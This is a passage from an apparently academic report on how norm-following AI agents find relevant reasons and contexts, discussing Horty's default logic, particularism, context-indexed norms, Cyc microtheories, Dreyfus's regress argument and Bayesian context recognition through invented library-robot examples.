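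Other philosophers keep the principles short and add a hedge. A careless hedge makes a principle empty, since "breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal" may amount to "breaking promises is wrong, except when it isn't". In Richard Holton's more careful version, an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", meaning that no other moral principle overrides this one, given the facts. This principle is short and true, but applying it requires knowing that nothing else in the situation matters, so the whole difficulty of judging relevance remains.

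A more promising kind of hedge depends on knowing why a principle holds. Väyrynen's example is inequality. Perhaps inequality is bad because it is unfair, in which case it isn't bad when people are worse off through their own free choice, since that isn't unfair. The same explanation covers the rule and its exceptions. Promises may work similarly. If they bind people because people freely and knowingly commit themselves, then fraud, threats and heavy sedation all cancel a promise for related reasons, and nobody has to list them. Someone who understood this could recognise an exception that no one had foreseen. This would help an agent follow norms, though the agent would still have to notice that Ben's story about his mother bears on what Ann knew.

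### Three defaults and a borrowed car

McKeever and Ridge show that principles can coexist with holism, but they do not give a procedure for working out which reasons take precedence. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) supplies one using default logic, to which Reiter's rule belongs. Schroeder regards it as a natural successor to Ross's theory, with defaults in place of prima facie duties.

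A default is a rule of the form X → Y, which lets a reasoner conclude Y from X unless something stands in the way. A reasoner starts with a set of facts, a set of defaults, and a ranking that puts some defaults above others. Three things can then happen to a default:

- The facts, together with anything already concluded, **trigger** it if they imply X. X then counts as a reason for Y.
- Another default can **exclude** it by concluding that it is out of play. X is then no reason for Y at all.
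- A triggered default of higher rank can **outweigh** it by supporting a conclusion that contradicts Y. X is still a reason for Y, but it loses.

The reasoner looks for a stable set of defaults, which contains exactly the triggered defaults that nothing excludes, outweighs or contradicts.

Ann's case needs three defaults:

- d1: Ann promised Ben the car → lend it.
- d2: an injured neighbour needs the car → don't lend it.
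- d3: Ben got the promise by fraud → exclude d1.

The ranking puts d2 above d1. What Ann should do then depends on the facts.

| Facts | Defaults in force | What happens to d1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | d1 | It wins | Lend the car |
| Promise, injured neighbour | d2 | d2 outweighs it | Keep the car, though the promise is still a reason |
| Promise, fraud | d3 | d3 excludes it | The promise is no reason to lend |
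| Promise, injured neighbour, fraud | d2, d3 | d3 excludes it | Keep the car, and the promise is no reason |

In the case with the neighbour and no fraud, Ann can't settle on d1 alone. The injury triggers d2, which ranks higher and has the opposite conclusion, so the set is not stable. If she settles on d2 alone, the set is stable because d2 outweighs d1, the only other triggered default, and Ann keeps the car.

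In the case with the fraud and no neighbour, d1 alone fails for another reason. The fraud triggers d3 and nothing blocks it, so a stable set has to include d3, and d1 then no longer applies. Ann is left with d3 and no conclusion about the car, though she may still lend it.

Ann keeps the car in both cases with an injured neighbour, but she has something to apologise for only in the one where Ben was honest, because her promise remains a reason only there. Across the whole table, the promise is a reason in two rows and not in the other two. Three fixed rules thus produce exactly the variation Dancy described. According to Schroeder, claims about reasons look holistic because they summarise the effects of all the defaults at once.

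The method also helps with the qualification problem. If Ann saw through the lie and promised anyway, a designer can add a fourth default that excludes d3, so that d1 applies again. The norm about promises doesn't get longer, because designers add exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, as separate rules when they think of them.

### What Horty's method takes as given

Someone still has to think of them. If the designer had never written d3, Ann's promise would remain in force however much evidence of fraud there was.

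The ranking of defaults also has to come from somewhere. A review of Horty's later book, *Reasons as Defaults*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Two defaults apply to him, that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans aren't. Without a ranking, the logic allows either conclusion. If the Quaker default has priority, the logic allows only the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist. Horty shows how a reasoner can derive the ranking by default reasoning, for instance from a rule that injuries take priority over outings. But that rule is another default, which also has to come from outside the method.

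The method's largest assumption is that the relevant facts have already been identified. The example supplied "Ben got the promise by fraud" as a fact. In real life, Ann would have to infer the fraud from Ben's story, a racing paper on his kitchen table, and a cheerful message from his sister that doesn't mention their mother. If she never connected them, her set of facts would contain only the promise, and by the method's logic it would correctly follow that she should lend the car. McCarthy gave much the same warning about the rowboat default.

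The number of defaults is also a difficulty. Three defaults form eight possible sets, which a person can test by hand, but thirty form more than a billion, so a program would again have to select the relevant defaults first.

Horty's theory is meant to explain what reasons are and how they support conclusions, and none of this counts against it as such an explanation. But it does mean that an agent equipped with the theory would be able to weigh reasons and would still need a way to find them.

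### The relevance problem without particularism

Even a good defence of general principles would not remove the relevance problem, because the problem does not arise only from moral reasons varying without limit. Act consequentialism, the simplest form of generalism, has a single principle with no exceptions, which is to do whatever has the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a common worry that an act has so many consequences, of such different kinds and often so far away, that nobody could work out the right act in time by applying this principle directly. Almost any fact might affect the consequences, so an agent with only this principle would face about the hardest possible search for relevant facts.

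A narrow rule reduces the search but does not eliminate it. Väyrynen asks whether a Jeep set up as a war memorial breaks the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's famous rule "No vehicles in the park". Even if the rule had no exceptions, someone would still have to decide whether the memorial is a vehicle. Briggs's robot had a similar difficulty with its one rule about towers of cans, and that difficulty did not depend on holism.

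So the problem arises even if particularism is false. If particularists are right, it gets worse, because the features that matter directly can then change from case to case, along with the evidence for them. How much worse depends on the kind of particularism. Some particularists hold that any consideration could be a reason in suitable circumstances. Their critics object that this "flattens" morality by putting killing on a level with the colour of someone's shoelaces. Dancy has developed one answer, that some features are reasons by default. Killing counts against an act unless something defeats it, whereas shoelace colour counts for nothing unless something enables it. An agent that knew which features were default reasons would know where to start looking. Hicks instead defends a minimal particularism, arguing that it escapes the objection because it adds few further commitments.

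Particularists also need to explain how anyone finds the relevant features without using principles. Dancy compares an experienced moral judge to a competent speaker who knows the word "and". The speaker understands "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and a parent's "And what do you think you are doing?" without tracing them back to one core meaning. Similarly, the judge knows the various differences that cruelty can make and can recognise a new one. This comparison describes the skill well but does not explain how it works.

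Other particularists have suggested that people compare a new case with ones they already know. In *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, a doctoral thesis defending particularism, Tuck (2025) objects that this can't explain how people judge before they have met many cases, or when a situation is unlike any they have met. Tuck proposes that people need to know only the reasons in their current situation, and that they learn how strong those reasons are by comparing them with one another. Tuck thinks there is no particular answer to why people take anything to be a reason in the first place, and that we simply accept that it is one. But people can only compare reasons that have already come to mind, so Tuck's account starts at about the same point as Horty's.

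Particularists have a practical worry about principles that does bear on the search. They think people who rely on principles tend to look only for the features their principles mention, and so miss others they would have seen by examining the case closely. The worry is reasonable, since Briggs's robot could miss a blocked fire exit this way. But close examination doesn't much help an agent that can't yet tell what to examine, and R2D1 failed despite being thorough.

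Generalists reply that a guide can be useful because it is too simple. Väyrynen points out that "Killing is wrong" works well as a guide in the actual world, even if most killings would be permissible in a world like that of the *Mad Max* films. Whether such a rule can omit its exceptions depends on how often they come up in the agent's surroundings. In a quiet reading room, a rule that omits two or three exceptions may go wrong only a few times a year.

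## Sorting norms by context and what it saves

A rule requiring quiet suits a reading room but not a swimming pool. An agent that indexes its norms by context applies such a rule only in the right context, and it never retrieves its swimming pool norms while it is in a library.

### Two ways of writing a norm

Malle and colleagues consider two notations for a norm that depends on a context. The first is a conditional, the usual form in logic:

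C → 𝔻(A)

The first formulation reads "if context C holds, then action A has the deontic value 𝔻". A deontic value is a status such as prescribed, prohibited or permitted. They prefer the second formulation, the relation 𝔻(A, C), which comes from their account of what a norm is and has no arrow between the context and the action.

Their reason is that the arrow gives bad results in reasoning about duties, and they cite a 1963 paper on the subject by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The arrow stands for material implication, and classical logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. Suppose Carla returns a library book late. "If Carla returned the book on time, she owes no fine" is then true, but only because she didn't return it on time. "If Carla returned the book on time, she should burn it" is true for the same reason. Similarly, a robot in a kitchen could prove any conditional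 that begins "if I am in a library", including "if I am in a library, I should shout", because it isn't in one. This would be a problem if the robot were planning a trip to a library.

Classical implication also allows no exceptions. If being in a library implies a duty of quiet, then being in a burning library implies it too.

The relation avoids both faults. It pairs one action with one context and implies nothing about unstored pairs. It also works with the scale from 0 to 1 for the strength of a demand, and Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to record how widely people follow the norm as a confidence interval around that number. The whole collection is like a table with a row for each action and a column for each context, and an agent in the library reads only the library column.

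A program could also index conditionals by their "if" part and retrieve them just as quickly. The time saved therefore comes from the indexing, and the reason to use the relation is that it supports sounder reasoning.

### Loading a set or following features

The agent still has to find the right column. The two routes that Malle and colleagues describe go back to their 2015 paper on norm networks, which explored two models of how contexts activate norms.

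On the first route, the agent recognises the context and loads its whole norm set. Suppose a robot enters a hall and sees rows of chairs, a lectern, a screen and forty people facing the same way. It can identify "lecture" as the most likely context without checking a fixed list of conditions, a method Malle and colleagues think implausible. All the lecture norms then become active, including some that nothing in view would have prompted, such as keeping one's phone silent when no phone is visible.

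On the second route, the robot retrieves norms in response to particular objects and people, without ever concluding that it is at a lecture. When it sees a chair with a coat on it, it retrieves the norm against taking somebody's seat, and when it sees the person speaking, it retrieves the norm against interrupting.

The two routes fail in different ways. A robot on the first route that mistakes a rehearsal for a lecture gets the whole set of norms wrong, and stays silent when the actors need a cue. The second route handles mixed settings better. At an evening reception in the reading room, the robot would retrieve norms about drinks when it saw the glasses and norms about books when it saw the shelves, without having to decide which kind of place it was in. But this route can miss norms that have no visible prompt, and it goes wrong when a feature appears outside its usual setting. For example,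 a politician's speech on a waiting-room television might stop the robot from talking to anyone.

A network of norms could combine some strengths of both. Malle and colleagues outline a version in which each node is an instruction to act, with a number for the strength of the demand, and each link gives the probability that two norms are active in the same context. They expect the strongest or most widely shared norms to form a core, with weaker ones around it. They also expect tight clusters of norms, one for each kind of context, with a few norms linking the clusters.

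In such a network, a row of bookshelves might activate "be quiet", which would activate "don't eat" and "put books back" because these norms often occur together. The agent would get most of the library norms from one or two cues. But "be quiet" would also be linked to concerts and funerals, so the agent would need another cue to pick the right set of norms. Malle and colleagues admit that little is known about how people's norm networks are organised, so an engineer copying one has to guess much of its structure.

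### Formal contexts and microtheories

Researchers were sorting knowledge by context well before anyone applied the idea to robots' norms, partly because a statement can be correct in the setting its author had in mind and dangerous outside it. *Context in Artificial Intelligence* describes McCarthy's example of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea long before that. A version that took account of the context of treatment would have to factor in the dehydration.

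In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, McCarthy proposed writing the context into the logic. The formula ist(c, p) means that the statement p is true in the context c. Holmes is an unmarried detective in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and a married Supreme Court justice in the context of American legal history. A program can store both facts without contradiction, just as it can store that people should keep quiet in a library and may shout in a playground.

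A reasoner that has ist(c, p) can "enter" c, work with plain p, and reattach the context to its conclusions when it leaves. In the library context, for example, the robot could reason that people should keep quiet and that its ringtone would break the quiet, so it should mute the ringtone. On leaving the context, it would record that this conclusion holds in libraries.

McCarthy compares ist(c, p) to the conditional "if c, then p", but points out two important differences. A context may stand for an endless collection of assumptions, only some of which anyone knows, and it can change what words mean. Depending on the context, "at Stanford" may mean that McCarthy works there or that he is there this afternoon. These differences fit well with Malle and colleagues' preference for a relation over a conditional.

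The largest early test of the idea was Cyc, a project led by Doug Lenat to write down human common sense as rules a computer could use. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalls that from 1984 to 1989 the team put every rule into one flat collection, and that this became harder as the collection grew. In 1989, with more than 100,000 rules, they divided it into hundreds of contexts, or microtheories. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, defines a microtheory in its glossary entry *Microtheory* as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions.

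Lenat uses the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" to show how many assumptions a rule can make. This one assumes that the person is about to go out, has a hand free, isn't swimming, lives after the invention of the umbrella, and isn't made of gingerbread. Repeating these assumptions in every rule about rain would be impractical, but a microtheory can state its assumptions once for all its rules. The list doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Lenat accepts that some assumptions will stay unstated until a wrong answer exposes them, so the qualification problem remains, but designers have fewer places to make repairs.

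Moving a statement from one context to another, which McCarthy and Lenat call lifting, can require stating assumptions that the original context left implicit. In Lenat's example, a microtheory about infantry combat assumes that everyone it mentions is a male soldier, and contains the rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. Outside that microtheory, the rule has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". Similarly, a library norm would need to begin with "if you are in a library" when moved outside the library context.

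Lifting is easier from a general context to a more specific one, because the specific context normally keeps the general one's assumptions. A designer could therefore store "don't hit people" once, in a general context, and let libraries, kitchens and elevators inherit it. A boxing ring would override it with its own norm.

Sorting rules by context also caused problems in Cyc. Whoever entered a new rule had to stop and choose its context, and a wrong choice could make Cyc give a wrong answer or fail to use knowledge it had. Some people ignored the contexts, which led to a few enormous ones. Cyc could also miss conclusions that depended on combining knowledge from different contexts. If one context contains "smoke means the building should be cleared" and another contains "there is smoke", a program answering a question in a third context may never combine them.

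The contexts also have to be the right size. If they are too broad, each one contains many irrelevant rules, and if they are too narrow, the program has to keep lifting rules between them. For norms, "indoors" is probably too broad and "the east reading room on a rainy Tuesday" too narrow. By 1998, Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat was proposing to describe each as a region in a space of twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic.

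### An invented example of the saving

Suppose a robot knows 200 contexts with 50 norms each, plus 100 general norms that apply everywhere, for a total of 10,100 norms. It is considering eight actions and compares each one with every norm it has to take into account. These numbers are invented.

| Situation | Norms to consider | Comparisons for 8 actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 contexts, unsorted | 10,100 | 80,800 |
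| 200 contexts, indexed | 150 | 1,200 |
| 400 contexts, unsorted | 20,100 | 160,800 |
| 400 contexts, indexed | 150 | 1,200 |
| 200 contexts, indexed, but unsure which of 5 applies | 350 | 2,800 |

Indexing norms by context cuts the work by a factor of about 67, not counting the work of recognising the context. The reduction grows as the robot learns more contexts, because norms for new places don't add to the work in old ones.

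As the last row shows, a robot that can't decide among five contexts could, as a safeguard, load the norms for all of them and still do less than 4% of the work it would do without sorting. It could then look for an action that all five contexts permit, such as whispering. If there is no such action, it would still have to decide which context it is in.

The saving is greater when norms have to be compared with one another. A robot that checks every pair of norms for conflicts must check about 51 million pairs in the unsorted collection, but only 11,175 among the 150 norms left after indexing.

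The savings depend on most norms being specific to a few contexts, as seems true of the norms people name for everyday scenes. If all 10,100 norms were general, indexing would save no comparisons. In this example, the general norms account for 800 of the 1,200 comparisons, so a designer who wants a faster robot should look at those first.

### Planning from prescriptions

A modern computer can easily make eighty thousand comparisons. The "computational explosion" that Malle and colleagues warn about arises when an agent checks whole courses of action. With eight options at each of six steps, the robot in the example has about 262,000 possible plans. Checking each plan once against the norms takes roughly 2.6 billion comparisons without an index and 39 million with one. But adding two more steps raises the indexed total to about 2.5 billion. Indexing therefore lets the robot plan two steps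 further ahead with about the same number of comparisons, which is useful but doesn't stop the explosion.

Malle and colleagues therefore suggest limiting what the agent plans for. On their account, prescriptions give the agent its goals, and the strength of the demand sets each goal's priority. Permissions confirm goals the agent already has. Prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a forbidden action or consequence.

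An agent could then plan mainly from the prescriptions for its context. These should be few enough to manage and, if they are the right ones, safe to pursue. Before pursuing any other goal, the agent compares that goal with the prescriptions. If nothing matches, it may ask a person, perhaps by remarking that the goal isn't among its duties. A library robot whose duties are shelving, answering calls and giving directions wouldn't need to consider the thousands of ways of rearranging the furniture.

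This is a sensible way to cut down the number of plans, but an agent can still pursue a permissible goal by forbidden means. Answering its owner's call is a duty, and the most direct way for the robot to do so is to talk aloud among the readers. The robot therefore still has to check the steps of its plan against prohibitions, which is feasible for a handful of plans. If the plan is to leave the library and talk in the corridor, the robot also has to look up the norms for the corridor before it gets there.

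Malle and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of contexts a robot must handle. A robot that clears tables in a cafeteria faces far fewer than one that follows its owner around town, and its designers can give it a list of reliable signs for recognizing each one. For many of the robots people may want, this could matter more than any improvement in planning.

### Leaving the active norms alone

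Once an agent has loaded the right norms, it has to decide how long to keep them. A robot that checked its context ten times a second would check it 36,000 times an hour, although the context in a reading room might change only once or twice an hour.

McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates what has changed and leaves the rest as it is, requires less computation. The robot loads the library norms at the door and keeps them active until something happens that could change the context. It doesn't need to keep checking that it still shouldn't shout. Ribino and Lodato take a related approach to plans, in which a robot keeps its plan and adds or removes actions as the social situation changes.

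The strategy comes from an early planning program called STRIPS, and for a time many researchers thought it had no basis in ordinary logic. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) shows that ordinary logic can support it if the program knows everything that could cause a given kind of change. Suppose a room contains a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks across the room and the robot carries the cat in a box. The cat could have changed colour only if one of them had painted or dyed it, and neither did, so it is the same colour as before. Rules that list the possible causes of a change can be short, because few actions change any one property, whereas a single action leaves countless properties unchanged.

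A designer could write a similar rule for norms. The active set stays the same unless the robot goes through a door, the clock reaches closing time, an alarm sounds, or a staff member announces an event. Until one of these happens, the robot doesn't need to recheck which norms apply.

The rule is reliable only if this list is complete. Lormand calls this kind of assumption, in a related method of Reiter's, "hugely and implausibly bold", because it requires knowing all the possible causes of an effect. Schubert was mainly concerned with small, predictable worlds, and thought the lack of a uniform way to decide who can affect what might limit the method. In a library, story hour may start without an announcement. The children arrive one or two at a time, somebody moves the cushions, and after ten minutes quiet is no longer required. No event on the list has occurred, so the robot keeps telling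 the children to be quiet.

Adding "a child arrives" to the list would fix this case, but the robot would then reconsider its norms whenever a child came in to return a book. Something in a library is always changing, even if it is only a reader turning a page, so the strategy depends on someone having worked out which changes matter. Lormand reports that the philosopher John Haugeland raised this difficulty about side effects in general, asking how a system can keep track of the important ones without constantly checking for them.

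### Looking things up and knowing what to look up

Sorting norms by context is a good answer to much of the computational frame problem. The computation needed to consult norms then depends on the size of the current set rather than on everything the agent has learned. Planning from prescriptions and leaving the active set unchanged reduce the work further.

A good index makes even an enormous store of information quick to search, as the search-engine example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Reasoning therefore does not have to be confined to a small store to finish in time, though Fodor's argument can seem to imply that it does. A robot could likewise have millions of norms and still fetch the right fifty immediately.

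But whoever types "banana" and "mandolin" has already decided that those words matter. Suppose a man in a black suit returns a pile of books to the robot at the library desk, all borrowed on his late wife's card. The robot looks up "returns desk" and finds that it should check for damage and mention any fines. It may also have excellent norms under "bereavement", but it won't consult them unless something about the man or the card prompts it to.

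This kind of error doesn't show up in the comparison counts. A robot that loaded its funeral norms in the library would also make 1,200 comparisons. It would be no better off than the person in Chow's example who considers only the top three items on a shopping list. The fifty norms an agent fetches are better than any other fifty only if it chooses the right key, the label under which it searches.

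In many systems, a person makes much of that choice. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) explains that microtheories speed up reasoning because, for certain types of problem, Cyc "knows, or is told" which ones it must consult and which are irrelevant. When Cyc is told, the person who set up the problem has selected them. When Cyc has to select them itself, it needs further knowledge about which contexts suit which problems. One fault Lenat listed in Cyc's first context system was the difficulty of deciding which context someone was asking a question from. McCarthy described how a program could step outside its current context, but regarded when it should do so as an entirely open question.

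Designers can choose most of the keys a cafeteria robot uses to sort norms by context before it leaves the factory, but a robot that moves among many places has to choose its own or get help from the people around it. Arnold and Scheutz (2022) argue in *Extended Norms* that what counts as a normative context may itself require negotiation, so the answer may not be stored anywhere. In a library, for example, the librarian, the parents and a man trying to read his newspaper may not yet agree on whether story hour has begun.

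## Whether recognising the context brings the problem back

An index of norms helps an agent only if it knows which context it is in. A robot may have indexed its norms under libraries, shops and funerals, but it still has to work out from its cameras and microphones that it is in a library. If that takes the same judgement of relevance as picking the right norms from an unsorted list, the index has only moved the difficulty. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) argues that recognising a context does require this judgement, and that a program trying to make it by rules would never reach a starting point.

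### The regress of contexts

The argument begins with a program's raw inputs, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. A single point means nothing alone, so the program has to use rules to combine points. Several rules may fit the same points, and the right one depends on the context. But the program can only recognise the context by using another rule.

In Dreyfus's example, a program has to pick out two dots in a picture as eyes. To do this, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated the relevant features, such as shape and hair, from the shadows and highlights. Those features are relevant only in a wider context, perhaps a domestic scene, where the program can expect faces. It must then recognise this scene as social rather than meteorological, so that it attends to the people and not the clouds. Recognising each context therefore depends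 on selecting relevant features, which in turn requires a wider context.

The same steps apply to norms. To follow the norm of quiet in libraries, a robot must recognise that it is in a library, which it might do by the bookshelves and the people reading. But a bookshop with armchairs has both, and so does a film set. Price tags would point to a shop, and a camera crew to a film set. The robot's cameras also register the pattern on the carpet and the number of ceiling lights. To examine the price tags and not the carpet, the robot needs some idea that things here may be for sale. That idea is itself a wider context, which the robot has to recognise by further features.

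Dreyfus was attacking a proposal much like context indexing. Marvin Minsky had suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. He called these descriptions "frames". In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls the objection that a program has to recognise the party before it can use the party frame, so it needs another frame for recognising parties, and so on.

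Wheeler reports a related difficulty that Terence Horgan and John Tienson raised. A system can't retrieve each item and then decide whether it is relevant, because it would have to retrieve everything. But it is hard to see how the system could judge an item's relevance before retrieving it. The library robot would have to retrieve its bereavement norms to find out whether they apply to the man in the black suit.

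Dreyfus considers two ways the regress might end. First, a program could start from objects that have the same significance in every context, if there are any. Dreyfus compares them to the red spot that always means mating time to a stickleback, and doubts that people's surroundings contain anything similar. A fire alarm comes close, but it has a different meaning during the weekly test. Second, a programmer could use a general sense of what matters to people to write out a hierarchy of contexts. Dreyfus objects that any fact may become important in some situation, so the programmer would have to make explicit everything that people take for granted.

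These objections rule out a sign that never misleads and a hierarchy that leaves nothing out, but an agent can get started without either. A robot can load its library norms when it sees the word "Library" over a door, without first establishing that signs matter here, much as a few cues can trigger a heuristic on Chow's account. The robot will sometimes be wrong, for instance in a shop that sells old signs, but only a system that must justify each choice of features before using them faces an endless regress.

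Dreyfus similarly grants that children begin with certain fixed responses, because otherwise learning could never start, and that they outgrow or override these as they mature. He says adults never have to identify a context from meaningless bits, because they carry their understanding of the situation over from the moment before and update it. He attributes this ability to having a body with needs and skills, but a robot can copy part of it by keeping the label "library" from one moment to the next.

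The regress shows that recognising a context has to start from something nobody has checked. It doesn't prove that a machine can't recognise contexts, and it leaves open how much computation recognition takes and how often it goes wrong.

### The cost of checking relations

Recognising the context might take more work than the index saves. Malle and colleagues point out that a relation often identifies a context, such as a person in a certain role performing a certain action in a certain space. A woman, a child and a book could be a parent reading aloud, a librarian lending the book, or a librarian telling the child off for drawing in it. Many relations could hold among the things in a scene, and some only become apparent over time. Malle and colleagues note that testing every possible one would be inefficient.

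Suppose a robot has registered 30 objects and people, and knows 20 relations that can hold between two things, such as "is waiting for". Order matters, because a reader may be waiting for a librarian who isn't waiting for the reader. There are 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, so checking every relation for every pair takes 870 × 20 = 17,400 checks.

Relations among three things, such as one person handing an object to another, require far more checks. There are 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360 ordered triples, so 20 such relations require 487,200 checks. In the earlier example with 200 contexts, the index saved 79,600 comparisons. Recognising the context would take this robot about six times as much work as knowing it saved. In a room with 60 objects, the relations among three things alone would take 4.1 million checks.

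But this calculation assumes that the robot goes through a list of relations, and a robot with trained perception doesn't have to. A typical image classifier performs the same series of operations on a picture whether it contains 30 objects or 60. It has learned from labelled pictures which patterns go with libraries, and it doesn't test each pair of objects for possible relations. In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought that recognising the relations that define contexts was out of reach for artificial agents, but models that accept images can now describe who is handing what to whom in an ordinary photograph.

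Attention can also reduce the computation needed, as Malle and colleagues suggest. Once a robot tentatively classifies a scene as a lecture, it can check whether the people are facing the speaker and ignore thousands of other relations. The amount of computation is therefore a good reason not to enumerate every relation, but it doesn't prove that recognising a context repeats the frame problem.

### An alarm that is not on the list

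A robot could recognise contexts with little computation and still overlook what matters. In one method that Malle and colleagues describe, an agent gathers features until one context becomes likely. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate this probability. It combines the probability of the context before the observation (the prior) with the probabilities of the observed feature in that context and outside it (the likelihoods).

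Suppose there is an emergency in the library on 1% of the occasions when the robot checks, so the prior is 0.01. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is an emergency and 0.001 if there isn't. When the robot hears the alarm, it calculates:

P(emergency | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.90

The estimate rises from 1% to about 90%, which is enough for the robot to drop the norm of quiet and start directing people to the exits.

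If the designer instead left the alarm off the list of features, the microphone still picks up the sound, but nothing in the calculation uses it. The robot's arithmetic is correct, but the estimate stays at 0.01, so the robot asks the people hurrying past to keep their voices down.

Further evidence can make the robot's estimate worse. For example, the list might include whether the readers are seated, which is true 95% of the time on an ordinary day and 30% of the time early in an emergency, when some people are still waiting to see whether it is real. The robot sees seated readers and lowers its estimate of the probability of an emergency from 0.01 to about 0.003. If the alarm had been on the list too, the combined estimate would have been about 0.74, assuming the two features are independent within each context.

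The list of contexts can have gaps as well. Suppose the building is on fire, but the robot knows only two contexts for it, reading hours, with a prior of 0.95, and story hour, with a prior of 0.05. The robot observes running and shouting, and assigns them a likelihood of 0.001 in reading hours and 0.3 in story hour. Bayes' rule gives a 94% probability of story hour, so the robot brings out the picture books instead of responding to the fire.

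Designers can add a test for surprise, so that the robot treats a scene as unknown if none of its contexts makes the observations likely. This would catch some gaps in the list of contexts, but it would miss an alarm that the robot doesn't count as an observation. A system that learns its own features doesn't need a designer to think of the alarm, but it still needs training data that lets it learn what alarms mean.

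The relevance problem does return when an agent has to recognise its context, because something has to determine which features count as evidence. Bayes' rule can weigh the evidence, as Horty's defaults can weigh reasons, but it doesn't choose the features. This is a more serious difficulty than the time needed to check relations, because a faster computer using the wrong features would still reach the wrong estimate.

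### Contexts that anyone could invent

Somebody also has to choose the contexts. Fodor made up the word "fridgeon" to show how much can depend on such choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Solutions to the technical frame problem typically rely on the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor was questioning that assumption, which is justified only with the right choice of objects and properties, and it is hard to state a principle that excludes fridgeons.

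A designer could invent contexts just as freely, for example by defining a "fridge-library" as any library while Fodor's fridge is on. This context is silly but fairly harmless, since the robot could attach its usual library norms to it and would go wrong only when the fridge was off.

A more troublesome invention is the "hushplace", defined as any situation in which one should be quiet. Funerals, exams and reading rooms are hushplaces, but burning libraries and story hours are not. The norm "be quiet in a hushplace" belongs to exactly one context and has no exceptions, which makes it a perfect index entry. But to recognise a hushplace, the robot has to work out whether it should be quiet, which is what it needed the index for.

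A designer who can invent contexts freely can make any norm context-specific, so evidence that norms are context-specific means little unless we know how the contexts were divided. In initial research, Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied to everyday scenes such as a boardroom and a jogging path, and 95% of the norms that people named applied to only one scene. This is encouraging because the scenes were ordinary and not defined by their norms. But a boardroom and a jogging path are very different, and the percentage would probably be lower for more similar places, such as a library, an archive and a museum.

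Sperber and Wilson's explanation of why people have no use for fridgeons suggests how to tell a good category from a bad one. Nothing further follows once you infer that every particle is a fridgeon, so the inference is not worth the effort. If you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have consequences of their own. By this standard, "library" is a good context, because a robot that knows it is in one can infer that the readers want quiet, that the staff can answer questions, and that the building will close in the evening. "Fridge-library" adds nothing to this, and "hushplace" gives the robot only the norm that defines it.

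The test eliminates the silly categories, but Sperber and Wilson accept that some odd systems of concepts, such as astrology, also allow many inferences. They add that thinking mostly serves its biological purpose through theories that are roughly true. A robot's designers therefore have to find out which categories people use and which predict their behaviour.

How well an index of norms works depends on its categories, and even sensible categories can conflict. A library belongs with hospital wards for norms about noise, with computer rooms for norms about drinks, and with tool-hire shops for norms about returning things on time, so no single division suits all of these norms. The designer can choose one division and store the exceptions, or file each norm under several overlapping labels, which gives the robot more labels to recognise.

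### Norms that change the context

So far, this report has treated the context as something the agent identifies first and then uses to look up norms. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), argue that norms and contexts shape each other, because norms have reasons behind them. Two adults telling crude jokes should stop when they walk into an elementary school. But if they are there to do maintenance in the summer, perhaps they can carry on, since the norm exists to protect children and the children are away. Conversely, if a bartender has to bring their child into a rowdy bar for a short time, a norm that is usually absent there applies, even though the place is still a bar.

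A robot that had filed this norm under "school" would get both cases wrong. It would reproach the maintenance workers and tolerate crude jokes in front of the bartender's child. A designer could handle both cases by filing the norm under "children within earshot" instead, so they count more against using place names as labels than against indexing. But the designer has to know why people have the norm to find the better label, and that reason will also produce exceptions to it, such as when the only child within earshot is a baby too young to understand.

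Arnold and Scheutz describe another problem that a better label doesn't easily fix. Someone in a library needs urgent medical help, and nobody expects the medical team to be silent. The team then takes the patient out through an office and a bookshop. In each place, people should stop what they are doing and avoid bothering the team with other requests. The emergency makes the three places a single context for a few minutes. A robot that changed its norms at every doorway might make way for the team in the library but send them to the back of the queue in the bookshop.

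However, the emergency doesn't suspend everything. An electrician making a critical repair in the utility room should continue, because that work is also urgent and concerns safety. The robot has to understand the emergency norm's purpose to work out where it applies, since no wall or doorway marks the boundary.

Arnold and Scheutz also doubt that the situations a norm covers must share any feature. Customers should pay before leaving a shop, whatever it sells and however it is arranged, and a clerk may ask them to pay at a counter outside. Places of payment resemble each other in overlapping ways. Many have a counter, some a desk or a cash register, and others only a self-checkout scanner. More exact borders don't necessarily help, since defining a shop's threshold to the inch could make the norm less workable than leaving it vague.

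These are imagined cases, and Arnold and Scheutz didn't test people or robots on them. A defender of indexing could add a context for each one, such as "school without children" or "medical team passing through". This works for cases somebody has foreseen. But if the designer keeps redefining contexts until every norm is correct for its context, the contexts become hushplaces, which the robot can recognise only by working out what the norms require. Knowing the reasons for norms would let an agent handle some new cases without a new entry, although it would still have to notice the child in the bar.

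### Ways to stop the regress

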